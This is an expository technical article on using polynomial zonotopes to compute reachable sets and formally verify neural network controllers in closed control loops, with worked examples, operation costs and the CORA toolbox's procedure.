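# Polynomial zonotopes for verifying neural network controllers

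## Verifying a neural network in a control loop

Polynomial zonotopes are a way to represent sets of points, including sets with curved boundaries. Engineers use them to verify neural network controllers, which receive the state of a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a spacecraft, and return the commands that steer it. Verifying a controller means proving that the system behaves as required from every permitted starting state and under every permitted disturbance. Simulation cannot prove this because each run follows only one starting state, and infinitely many are permitted.

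*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of verification problem. Open-loop verification considers the network alone and aims to show that its outputs for a given set of inputs have some property, for example that an image classifier keeps its answer when the image contains a little noise. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a dynamical system, so each output influences the next input. Any inaccuracy in a computed set then feeds back into the network, which makes the closed-loop problem harder over long time horizons.

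### The sampled loop

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state $x$ is a vector of numbers, such as positions and velocities, and it changes according to a differential equation

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),$$

where $u$ is the control input that the network supplies and $w$ is a disturbance that may take any value in a known set $\mathcal{W}$. Controllers usually run on digital hardware, so the network does not act continuously. At the times $0, \Delta t, 2\Delta t, \dots$ it reads the state and returns a control input, and this input stays constant until the next reading. The interval between two readings is a control cycle. During the cycle the plant keeps moving while the command stays the same, even if the state on which the network based that command is already out of date.

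*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a small example. A ball sits at the end of a massless rod, and the network applies a torque $T$ at the pivot. With the competition's values for mass, length, gravity and friction, the angle $\theta$ from the upright position obeys $\ddot{\theta} = 2\sin\theta + 8T$. The network updates $T$ every 0.05 seconds. At the start, $\theta$ lies between 1.0 and 1.175 and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 seconds until 1 second, $\theta$ must stay between 0 and 1. A proof has to cover every starting state in these ranges over twenty control cycles.

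Sampling is part of the verification problem and affects the result. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so its developers analysed each benchmark without holding the controller's output constant between updates, which is strictly a different loop.

### Reachable sets, enclosures and specifications

The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time:

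$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w(\cdot)) \mid x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ w(s) \in \mathcal{W} \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the solution of the differential equation with the network in the loop, and $\mathcal{X}_0$ is the set of initial states. Reachable sets at single time points are not enough to prove safety, because the pendulum could swing past the limit and back between two time points. Tools therefore also compute the reachable set of each time interval, which is the union of $\mathcal{R}(t)$ over all $t$ in the interval.

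A specification states what these sets must satisfy. Safety specifications require the system to stay out of an unsafe set or inside a safe one. For example, the competition's TORA benchmark models a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it, and all four state variables must stay between -2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Reach specifications require the system to reach a target region. In one example, a simple car model that starts roughly ten length units from the origin must enter a small box around the origin within 10 seconds. A navigation benchmark combines the two by requiring the system to avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and be in a goal region at the end.

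For most classes of system, nobody can compute the exact reachable set, as Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues note in *Manual v2026*, the handbook of the MATLAB toolbox CORA. Even the network alone is difficult to handle exactly. If its $v$ neurons use the ReLU function $\max(0,x)$, the exact output set can be a union of up to $2^v$ convex sets, according to Kochdumper and colleagues. A network with fifty neurons could require about $10^{15}$ of them. Tools therefore compute an enclosure $\mathcal{E}$, which provably contains the reachable set $\mathcal{R}$ and may contain more.

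If the enclosure $\mathcal{E}$ does not touch the unsafe set, neither does the set $\mathcal{R}$ inside it, so the system is safe. A reach specification holds if the enclosure at some time before the deadline lies wholly within the goal. Failing either check does not prove that the system violates the specification. For example, if the pendulum's largest possible angle after half a second is 0.97 but the enclosure extends to 1.02, the safety check fails for a limit of 1 even though no run of the pendulum crosses that limit.

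Proving a violation requires a state that the system certainly reaches. An inner approximation, a set that contains only reachable states, can provide one. So can a single run, but a numerical simulation of it is approximate. CORA's entrants in the competition therefore simulate random runs first and, if one breaks the specification, recompute that run with sets before they report a violation. Sasaki and colleagues accordingly record three verdicts (verified, falsified and unknown), and a safe controller can still receive "unknown".

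### Four ways to write a set

How often a safe controller ends up as "unknown" depends heavily on the format of the sets. The simplest format is the interval, a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate:

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\, x \in \mathbb{R}^n \mid l_i \le x_i \le u_i,\ i = 1,\dots,n \,\}.$$

An example in two dimensions is the box with $x_1 \in [-2,4]$ and $x_2 \in [-1,3]$. Intervals require little computation, but they cannot represent any relation between coordinates, so each value of $x_1$ may occur with each value of $x_2$.

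A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and generator vectors $g_i$, each multiplied by its own factor between -1 and 1:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i g_i \;\Big|\; \beta_i \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

The zonotope with centre $(1,1)$ and generators $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ consists of the points $(1+\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3,\ 1+\beta_1-\beta_2)$, which fill a hexagon. The tightest box around the hexagon is the interval just given, and it is strictly larger. For instance, its corner $(4,3)$ is not in the hexagon, since $x_1 = 4$ forces all three factors to equal 1 and then $x_2 = 1$. Multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix gives the exact image of the zonotope under that matrix. Zonotopes are always convex (the straight line between any two of their points stays inside) and symmetric about the centre.

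Star sets drop the symmetry. A star set has a centre and basis vectors $v_i$, and its coefficients satisfy a system of linear inequalities:

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;\Big|\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}.$$

The star set with centre $(0,0)$, basis vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the inequalities $\alpha_2 \ge 0$, $\alpha_2 \ge \alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2 \le \tfrac12(\alpha_1 + 1)$ is the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU neuron for inputs between -1 and 1. No zonotope equals it, because a triangle has no centre of symmetry. Star sets in this form are still convex, however, because linear inequalities can only define convex sets.

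A Taylor model encloses a function by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error:

$$T(x) = \{\, p(x) + y \mid y \in I \,\}, \qquad x \in D.$$

Althoff and colleagues give the example of $\cos x$ on $D = [-1,1]$, which lies within $1 - 0.5x^2 + [-0.15, 0.15]$. The true error is at most about 0.04, so the remainder interval is valid but loose. As $x$ runs through $D$, a vector of such polynomials traces out a set that can be curved.

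Polynomial zonotopes combine features of the last format and ordinary zonotopes. Their generators can be multiplied by products of powers of shared factors, so the sets can have curved boundaries.

### Wrapping

Wrapping is the error that arises when a procedure covers a set with a simpler shape at every step. For example, if an upright square is rotated by 45 degrees and enclosed in an upright box, the box has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the square's. If each new box is rotated and enclosed in the same way, the enclosure after eight steps has sides 16 times as long as the original square's, even though the square itself is back where it began. Zonotopes avoid this particular error because rotation is a matrix multiplication, which maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.

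Neural networks and nonlinear plants bend sets as well as rotate them, and no convex set can represent a bent one exactly. For example, the states $(x, x^2)$ for $x$ between -1 and 1 form an arc with zero area, but its convex hull has area $4/3$. The point $(0, 0.5)$ is not on the arc but lies halfway between two points that are, so every convex enclosure contains it. If that point is unsafe, no zonotope or star set can prove safety unless the arc is split into pieces. In a control loop, the extra points also become starting states for the next cycle. The network then computes commands for states the plant can never be in, and the next enclosure has to include the resulting states.

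### Lost dependency

The other source of growing error, independent of shape, is treating repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns $[-2,2]$ because it treats the two occurrences as separate numbers from $[-1,1]$. If both occurrences are instead represented by the same factor $\alpha$, they cancel and the result is 0.

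Feedback control depends on the control input cancelling part of the state. Let the plant be $\dot{x} = u$ with a control cycle of half a second, and let the controller return $u = -x$. After one cycle the state is $x + 0.5u = 0.5x$, so an initial set $[-1,1]$ shrinks to $[-0.5,0.5]$. A tool that stores the states and control inputs as separate intervals, both $[-1,1]$, computes $[-1.5,1.5]$ for the same cycle. After ten cycles the true set extends about 0.001 from the origin and the computed set about 58, so the stable controller appears unstable.

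Althoff and colleagues give a less artificial example, bounding $\sin(x_1)\,x_2 + x_1^2$ for $x_1 \in [-1,2]$ and $x_2 \in [0,1]$. Interval arithmetic returns $[-0.841, 5]$, but reaching the lower end would require $x_1 = -1$ in the sine and $x_1 = 0$ in the square at the same time. A Taylor model of order up to ten returns $[-0.233, 4.909]$, which is very close to the true range. A first-order Taylor model returns $[-3.69, 6.74]$, which is wider than the interval result because a linear function fits so poorly over this domain that the remainder adds more width than tracking $x_1$ removes. Tracking dependencies therefore helps only if the format can also approximate the function closely enough.

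Dependencies can also be lost when a tool converts one format into another. JuliaReach, for example, uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and Kochdumper and colleagues attribute part of its slower performance to the dependencies lost in that conversion. Tools that use Taylor models throughout avoid the conversion, but they put whatever the polynomial cannot represent into a remainder interval, which Kochdumper and colleagues report grows rapidly. They have an interest in this comparison because they are testing rival tools against their own method, but the mechanism they describe follows from the definitions.

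Reachable sets computed with polynomial zonotopes can still explode in size. On the competition's spacecraft docking benchmark, which lasts 40 control cycles of one second each, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set exploded and it returned "unknown".

### CORA and the order of the computation

CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer, is a MATLAB toolbox for computing reachable sets. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich develops it, and Althoff, Niklas Kochdumper, Tobias Ladner, Maximilian Perschl and Mark Wetzlinger wrote the current manual. On the project's website, *A Tool for Continuous Reachability Analysis*, the developers stress that users can exchange one set format for another without changing the reachability code. When a format cannot express the result of an operation exactly, CORA returns an over-approximation that still contains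 the true set. According to the manual, the outcome also depends heavily on the user's settings, and a poor choice can make an enclosure uselessly large.

Kochdumper and colleagues built their closed-loop method into CORA, and the CORA team used polynomial zonotopes in the 2026 competition. The computation runs in this order:

1. Represent the set. The user gives the initial states, and CORA writes them as a polynomial zonotope. For the pendulum this means $\theta = 1.0875 + 0.0875\,\alpha_1$ and $\dot{\theta} = 0.1 + 0.1\,\alpha_2$, with both factors between -1 and 1.
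2. Pass the set through the network. CORA replaces each neuron's activation function by a polynomial and adds a bound on the error. The result is a set of control inputs in terms of the same factors $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, plus new ones for the errors.
3. Pass the set through the plant. CORA joins states and control inputs into one set, without cutting the links between them, and encloses the motion over one control cycle. This yields a set for the end of the cycle and sets for the time in between.
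4. Reduce the set. The network and the plant both add generators, so CORA replaces many of them by fewer, in such a way that the new set contains the old one. In a deep network it may have to do this between layers as well.
5. Check the specification. CORA compares the sets with the unsafe or goal region. If time remains, the set at the end of the cycle returns to step 2; the pendulum goes round twenty times.

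## Describing a set with a polynomial zonotope

A single factor $\alpha$ is enough to describe the arc $(x, x^2)$ from the wrapping example exactly:

$$\Big\{\, \alpha \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \alpha^2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\Big|\; \alpha \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

An ordinary zonotope with the same two generators has a separate factor for each. The two factors vary independently, so the zonotope fills the whole square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$. In a polynomial zonotope, one factor can appear in several terms, with a different power in each.

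### The definition

A polynomial zonotope in $n$ dimensions consists of a constant offset $c$, a matrix $G$ of dependent generators, a matrix $G_I$ of independent generators and an exponent matrix $E$:

$$\mathcal{PZ} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big( \prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{E_{(k,i)}} \Big) G_{(\cdot,i)} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, G_{I(\cdot,j)} \;\Big|\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

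Here $G_{(\cdot,i)}$ is the $i$-th column of $G$. Each of the $h$ dependent generators is multiplied by a product of powers of the dependent factors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_p$. Column $i$ of $E$ lists the exponents for generator $i$, which are non-negative integers, with one row for each factor. Each of the $q$ independent generators has its own factor $\beta_j$, which appears nowhere else. The short form of the set is $\langle c, G, G_I, E \rangle$.

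Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the definition with a set in two dimensions:

$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix},\quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad G_I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third column of $E$ is $(3,1)$, so the third dependent generator has the multiplier $\alpha_1^3 \alpha_2$. Written out, the points of the set are

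$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\beta_1.$$

The offset alone is the point $(4,4)$. The first generator stretches it into a horizontal segment from $(2,4)$ to $(6,4)$. The second generator turns the segment into a parallelogram with corners $(1,2)$, $(5,2)$, $(7,6)$ and $(3,6)$, which is still an ordinary zonotope.

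The third generator adds no new factor, so $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ determine both a point of the parallelogram and how far this term shifts it along the diagonal. The corners $(7,6)$ and $(1,2)$, where the two factors have equal signs, move up to $(9,8)$ and $(3,4)$, while $(5,2)$ and $(3,6)$ move down to $(3,0)$ and $(1,4)$. Points with $\alpha_1 = 0$ or $\alpha_2 = 0$ do not move. Because the shift depends on the third power of $\alpha_1$, it grows slowly at first and is only $(0.25, 0.25)$ for $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$. This cubic dependence bends the two sides of the parallelogram on which $\alpha_2$ is constant, while the other two stay straight.

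Finally, the independent generator sweeps the shape one unit to the left and right. The resulting set is not convex. It contains $(0,4)$ and $(2,0)$ but not their midpoint $(1,2)$, because at height 2 every point in the set has $x_1 \ge 2$.

Splitting the generators into two kinds trades off accuracy against speed. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) explain in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that computations on the dependent generators are exact but slow, whereas computations on the independent ones are fast but often over-approximate. They write the offset as an extra column of $G$ whose exponents are all zero. This doesn't change the set, but by their count the example has five generators instead of four.

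### Identifiers

The exponent matrix shows how terms depend on each other within one set. A verification run handles several sets at once, such as the states and the control inputs, and must track whether $\alpha_1$ in one set is the same variable as $\alpha_1$ in another. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore give each dependent factor a unique integer identifier and store the identifiers with the set. Two sets that contain the same identifier share that factor.

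Suppose one set has the factors with identifiers 1 and 2, and another has those with identifiers 2 and 3. Before combining them, the software builds the common list 1, 2, 3 and gives both exponent matrices one row per entry:

$$E_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

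The new rows contain only zeros. Any factor to the power zero is 1, so neither set changes, but row 2 now refers to the same variable in both matrices. A factor unrelated to any earlier one gets a new identifier. Independent factors have no identifiers, so the software cannot match them between sets. Kochdumper and colleagues omit the identifiers from their notation for simplicity, and the formulas below do the same.

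### Why the sparse form replaced the form of 2013

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013 in a form without an exponent matrix. It reserved a generator for every product of the dependent factors up to a chosen degree $\mu$, whether the set needed that product or not. For $p$ factors the number of generators is

$$h = \binom{\mu + p}{p}.$$

With 20 factors and degree 10, this comes to 30,045,015 generators. Kochdumper and Althoff use this figure for a one-dimensional set with a single term, $\alpha_1 \cdots \alpha_{19}\,\alpha_{20}^{10}$. The figure correctly counts all products of total degree up to 10, but the exponents in their term add up to 29, and for that degree the formula gives about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ generators. The sparse form needs one generator and one column of exponents for the same set.

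The older form also required fixing the highest degree before the computation started, and any product of higher degree had to be over-approximated. A low limit keeps the number of generators manageable (231 for 20 factors and degree 2), but it rules out terms like $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$. In the sparse form, the degree can rise whenever the computation produces a higher power.

### Operations and what they cost

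The closed-loop procedure manipulates these sets with a handful of matrix operations. The table lists the costs that Kochdumper and Althoff derive for them.

| Operation | Result | Cost in dimension $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by an $m \times n$ matrix | exact | $O(mn^2)$ |
| Minkowski sum with a zonotope | exact | $O(1)$ |
| Minkowski sum of two polynomial zonotopes | exact if the sets are unrelated | $O(n)$ |
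| Exact addition | keeps shared dependent factors | $O(n^2 \log n)$ |
| Cartesian product with new identifiers | exact if the sets are unrelated | $O(n)$ |
| Quadratic map to $m$ dimensions | exact without independent generators, otherwise an enclosure | $O(n^3 \log n + n^3 m)$ |
| Matching identifiers | same sets, common list of factors | $O(n^2)$ |
| Merging terms with equal exponents | same set, fewer generators | $O(n^2 \log n)$ |
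| Enclosing zonotope | enclosure | $O(n^2)$ |

Two assumptions make these complexities look low. Kochdumper and Althoff do not count the work of joining matrices, so a sum can be $O(1)$. They also assume that the numbers of generators and factors grow only in proportion to $n$. That holds as long as order reduction keeps removing generators. Without it, the quadratic map alone would soon make the sets too large to handle.

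An affine map, such as the weights and biases of a network layer, acts on the offset and the generators and leaves the exponents alone:

$$A\,\mathcal{PZ} + b = \langle Ac + b,\ AG,\ AG_I,\ E \rangle.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the matrix $A = (1\ \ {-1})$ gives the difference $x_1 - x_2$. The offset and the third generator both become zero, which leaves $2\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 + \beta_1$, which lies between -4 and 4. Computing the difference from the separate ranges $x_1 \in [0,10]$ and $x_2 \in [0,8]$ would give the wider interval $[-8,10]$.

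#### Adding sets

The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second. For polynomial zonotopes the software adds the offsets, lists all generators side by side and gives every dependent factor a new identifier:

$$\mathcal{PZ}_1 \oplus \mathcal{PZ}_2 = \Big\langle c_1 + c_2,\ [G_1\ G_2],\ [G_{I,1}\ G_{I,2}],\ \begin{pmatrix} E_1 & 0 \\ 0 & E_2 \end{pmatrix} \Big\rangle.$$

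The zeros in the exponent matrix separate the factors of one set from those of the other. This is correct for a disturbance that has nothing to do with the state. When the second set is an interval $[l,u]$, such as an error bound, its midpoint joins the offset and its half-widths become independent generators:

$$\mathcal{PZ} \oplus [l,u] = \langle c + \tfrac12(u+l),\ G,\ [G_I\ \ \tfrac12\operatorname{diag}(u-l)],\ E \rangle.$$

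If both sets depend on the same factors, the Minkowski sum discards that relation. Exact addition, written $\boxplus$, keeps it by placing the exponents next to each other in the same rows:

$$\mathcal{PZ}_1 \boxplus \mathcal{PZ}_2 = \langle c_1 + c_2,\ [G_1\ G_2],\ [G_{I,1}\ G_{I,2}],\ [E_1\ E_2] \rangle.$$

Kochdumper and Althoff show the difference on the system $\dot{x} = -x + x^2$, with initial states $x = \alpha_1$ and a time step of 1. One line of their algorithm adds the linear part $0.368\,\alpha_1$ to the quadratic part $0.632\,\alpha_1^2$. Exact addition gives a set that ranges from -0.054 to 1. A zonotope requires replacing $\alpha_1^2$ with $0.5 + 0.5\,\alpha_2$, where $\alpha_2$ is a new factor, and the sum then ranges from -0.368 to 1. A Minkowski sum of the two polynomial zonotopes also begins at -0.368, so storing $\alpha_1^2$ is not enough on its own to give the tighter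 set. These intervals are not yet the reachable set, because the algorithm adds further terms for the motion during the step.

Exact addition does not preserve relations between independent factors. For $x = \beta_1$, it evaluates $x - x$ as $[-2,2]$, because each copy keeps its own independent generator.

#### Merging terms

After an exact addition, several generators may have the same column of exponents. CORA's "compact" operation sorts the columns of $E$, finds equal ones and adds their generators. For example, $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 3\alpha_1\alpha_2$ becomes $5\alpha_1\alpha_2$.

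Merging does not change the set, but it can make later enclosures much tighter. In the earlier example with the controller $u = -x$, the software first stores the state after one control cycle as two terms, $\alpha_1$ and $-0.5\,\alpha_1$. Bounding them separately would give the loose interval $[-1.5, 1.5]$ again, while bounding the merged term $0.5\,\alpha_1$ gives the true interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

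#### Joining states and control inputs

Before the plant moves, the procedure must stack the states and control inputs into one higher-dimensional set using the Cartesian product. The general version of this product gives the factors of the two sets new identifiers, so every state can occur with every control input. For $x = \alpha_1$ and $u = -\alpha_1$, it produces the full square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$, even though the true pairs lie on one of its diagonals.

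Kochdumper and colleagues therefore use a different version in the control loop. They can do so because a set of control inputs that comes out of the network still contains the exponent columns $E_1$ of the states, followed by new columns $E_2$. Writing its generators accordingly as $[G_2\ \hat{G}_2]$ and $[G_{I,2}\ \hat{G}_{I,2}]$, they stack the matrices like this:

$$\mathcal{PZ}_1 \times \mathcal{PZ}_2 = \Big\langle \begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ c_2 \end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} G_1 & 0 \\ G_2 & \hat{G}_2 \end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} G_{I,1} & 0 \\ G_{I,2} & \hat{G}_{I,2} \end{pmatrix},\ [E_1\ E_2] \Big\rangle.$$

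Each term of the states and the matching term of the control inputs form one longer generator. For $x = \alpha_1$ and $u = -\alpha_1$, this gives $(1,-1)\,\alpha_1$, which is exactly the diagonal. The same formula also preserves some relations between independent factors. An error in the state that also affects the control input keeps one factor $\beta_j$, whose generator has entries for both.

#### Quadratic maps

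A quadratic map takes a set $\mathcal{S}$ and matrices $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$ and returns the points $(s^T Q_1\, s, \dots, s^T Q_m\, s)$ for all $s$ in $\mathcal{S}$. Both the polynomials that replace the neurons and the Taylor expansion of the plant need this operation.

The result is exact if there are no independent generators. Multiplying two terms adds their exponents, so $\alpha_1$ times $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ gives $\alpha_1^4\alpha_2$, and the new generator has the entries $G_{(\cdot,j)}^T Q_i\, G_{(\cdot,l)}$. The number of terms rises quickly, since $h$ generators with a separate offset produce $h^2 + 2h$ new ones before merging. The three dependent generators in the example produce 15 columns, and nine remain after merging.

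Independent generators require a compromise. The software first treats their factors as extra dependent factors and multiplies everything out. It keeps the terms that contain only the original dependent factors, and it encloses all others by a zonotope, which goes back into $G_I$. The square of $x = 1 + \alpha + 0.1\beta$ shows the effect:

$$x^2 = 1 + 2\alpha + \alpha^2 + 0.2\beta + 0.2\alpha\beta + 0.01\beta^2.$$

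The last three terms contain $\beta$, so each receives its own independent factor, and the stored set becomes

$$1.005 + 2\alpha + \alpha^2 + 0.2\beta_1 + 0.2\beta_2 + 0.005\beta_3.$$

The true square lies in $[0, 4.41]$, but the stored set extends from $-0.4$ to $4.41$. Permanently turning $\beta$ into a dependent factor would avoid the error, but it would enlarge the exponent matrix and add products to every later map.

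Quadratic maps are also the operation where the sparse form saves the most. The older form costs $O(n^4 m)$ even when its degree is limited to two. (In the table that compares the two forms, Kochdumper and Althoff print $n \log n$ as the first term of the sparse cost. Their derivation sorts up to $h^2$ columns of exponents and arrives at $n^3 \log n$.)

### The enclosing zonotope

Several steps of the procedure must replace a polynomial zonotope, or part of one, with an ordinary zonotope. They do this by replacing each dependent generator's multiplier with a separate new factor, which requires finding the range of each multiplier.

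If at least one exponent in the column is odd, the multiplier covers $[-1,1]$, because one factor with an odd exponent can run from -1 to 1 while all other factors equal 1. The generator can therefore stay as it is, with a new factor in $[-1,1]$.

If all exponents are even and at least one is positive, as in $\alpha_1^2$ or $\alpha_1^2\alpha_2^4$, the multiplier is never negative and covers only $[0,1]$. This interval has its midpoint at 0.5 and extends 0.5 to either side, so

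$$[0,1]\,G_{(\cdot,i)} = 0.5\,G_{(\cdot,i)} + [-1,1]\cdot 0.5\,G_{(\cdot,i)}.$$

One half of the generator moves into the centre and the other half remains as a generator. Writing $\mathcal{H}$ for the columns with only even exponents and $\mathcal{K}$ for the others, the enclosing zonotope has

$$\text{centre } c + 0.5\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} G_{(\cdot,i)} \quad\text{and generators}\quad \big[\,0.5\,G_{(\cdot,\mathcal{H})}\ \ G_{(\cdot,\mathcal{K})}\ \ G_I\,\big].$$

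For the arc $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, this gives the rectangle $[-1,1]\times[0,1]$, which has half the area of the square we would get without the rule for even exponents.

The enclosure can still be loose, because terms that used to move together now move separately. Kochdumper and Althoff use the set

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^2$$

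as a test case. Its zonotope is centred at the origin and has the generators $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. In the first coordinate it covers $[-2.5, 2.5]$, while the true range is $[-1.5, 2.5]$. In the second coordinate it covers $[-3.5, 3.5]$ instead of $[-1.5, 3.5]$. The upper bounds are exact in both cases, and all of the excess lies on the lower side.

### Which sets convert exactly

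An ordinary zonotope is a polynomial zonotope in which $E$ is the identity matrix, so each factor appears once and to the first power. Intervals are a special case of ordinary zonotopes, so the procedure can represent a box of initial states as a polynomial zonotope.

Taylor models also convert exactly. Each variable ranges over an interval, so the conversion writes it as the interval's midpoint plus the half-width times a dependent factor. For the remainder interval, the conversion adds the midpoint to the offset and represents the half-width in each dimension with one independent generator. For example, the Taylor model $1 - 0.5x^2 + [-0.15, 0.15]$ of the cosine on $[-1,1]$ becomes $1 - 0.5\,\alpha_1^2 + 0.15\,\beta_1$.

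That case is easy because $x$ already runs from -1 to 1. If $x$ runs from 0 to 2, then $x = 1 + \alpha_1$, and the single term $x^2$ becomes $1 + 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_1^2$. The number of terms grows with more variables and higher powers, and Kochdumper and Althoff give a worst-case complexity of $O(n^{4+n}\log n)$. In later computations, the remainder of a Taylor model stays a box, while the independent generators of a polynomial zonotope form a zonotope. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, this is why polynomial zonotopes avoid the rapid remainder growth of Taylor models.

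Bounded polytopes, which are the convex hulls of finitely many corner points, are the least obvious case. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes*, prove that each of them equals a polynomial zonotope. Their proof starts from the corners, since a single point is a polynomial zonotope without generators, and then joins sets by their convex hull. The hull of $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$ consists of the points

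$$\tfrac12(1+\lambda)\,s_1 + \tfrac12(1-\lambda)\,s_2, \qquad s_1 \in \mathcal{S}_1,\ s_2 \in \mathcal{S}_2,\ \lambda \in [-1,1].$$

Because $\lambda$ also lies between -1 and 1, it can serve as one more dependent factor. For example, the triangle around a ReLU neuron, with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equals

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_2 - \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2.$$

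When $\alpha_1 = 1$, the terms with $\alpha_2$ cancel, leaving only the corner $(1,1)$. When $\alpha_1 = -1$, they add together, and varying $\alpha_2$ traces the opposite side.

Building a polynomial zonotope from a polytope's corners can use more generators than necessary. The hull of two sets with $h_1$ and $h_2$ generators has $2h_1 + 2h_2 + 1$ generators. Joining the corners in pairs, then joining those pairs, and so on, gives 5 generators for a polytope with 4 corners, 21 for one with 8, and 85 for one with 16. A square therefore gets five generators when built from its corners, though it needs only two as a zonotope. The representation is not unique, as *M-Representation of Polytopes* (2023) also notes, so its size depends on how it is built.

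The exponents in these descriptions are all 0 or 1, but a set with such exponents is not always a polytope. Kochdumper and Althoff give an example in the polytope paper. The set with generators $(1.5,-0.5)$ for $\alpha_1$, $(-0.5,-2)$ for $\alpha_2$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$ for $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ is a polytope, but swapping the generators for $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ gives a set that is not.

### Adding constraints

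Polynomial zonotopes lack two operations. The intersection of two of them need not be a polynomial zonotope, and neither need their union. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, close this gap with polynomial equations that restrict the factors:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big( \prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{E_{(k,i)}} \Big) G_{(\cdot,i)} \;\Big|\; \sum_{i=1}^{q} \Big( \prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{R_{(k,i)}} \Big) A_{(\cdot,i)} = b,\ \alpha_k \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

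The matrices $A$ and $R$ play the same role in the equations as $G$ and $E$ do in the set, and $q$ is now the number of terms in the equations. There are no separate independent generators, since each $\beta_j$ can become a dependent factor that appears only once. Without equations, the definition reduces to a polynomial zonotope. If $E$ and $R$ are identity matrices, it reduces to a constrained zonotope, which is a zonotope whose factors must satisfy linear equations. *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (Gheorghe and Stoican, 2026) uses the same two special cases.

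Equations can also express inequalities. The unit disc, for example, consists of the points $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$ that satisfy

$$\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2 - 0.5\,\alpha_3 = 0.5.$$

The factor $\alpha_3$ does not appear in the coordinates. As it varies from -1 to 1, the sum of squares can take every value from 0 to 1. The same construction represents any ellipsoid exactly.

For an intersection, the software keeps the first set and requires its point to equal some point of the second set, which adds $n$ equations in $n$ dimensions. A union uses two extra factors that must satisfy $\alpha_1\alpha_2 = 1$, which is only possible if both are 1 or both are -1. A further equation sets all factors of the second set to zero in the first case and all factors of the first set to zero in the second case, so each case leaves one of the two sets.

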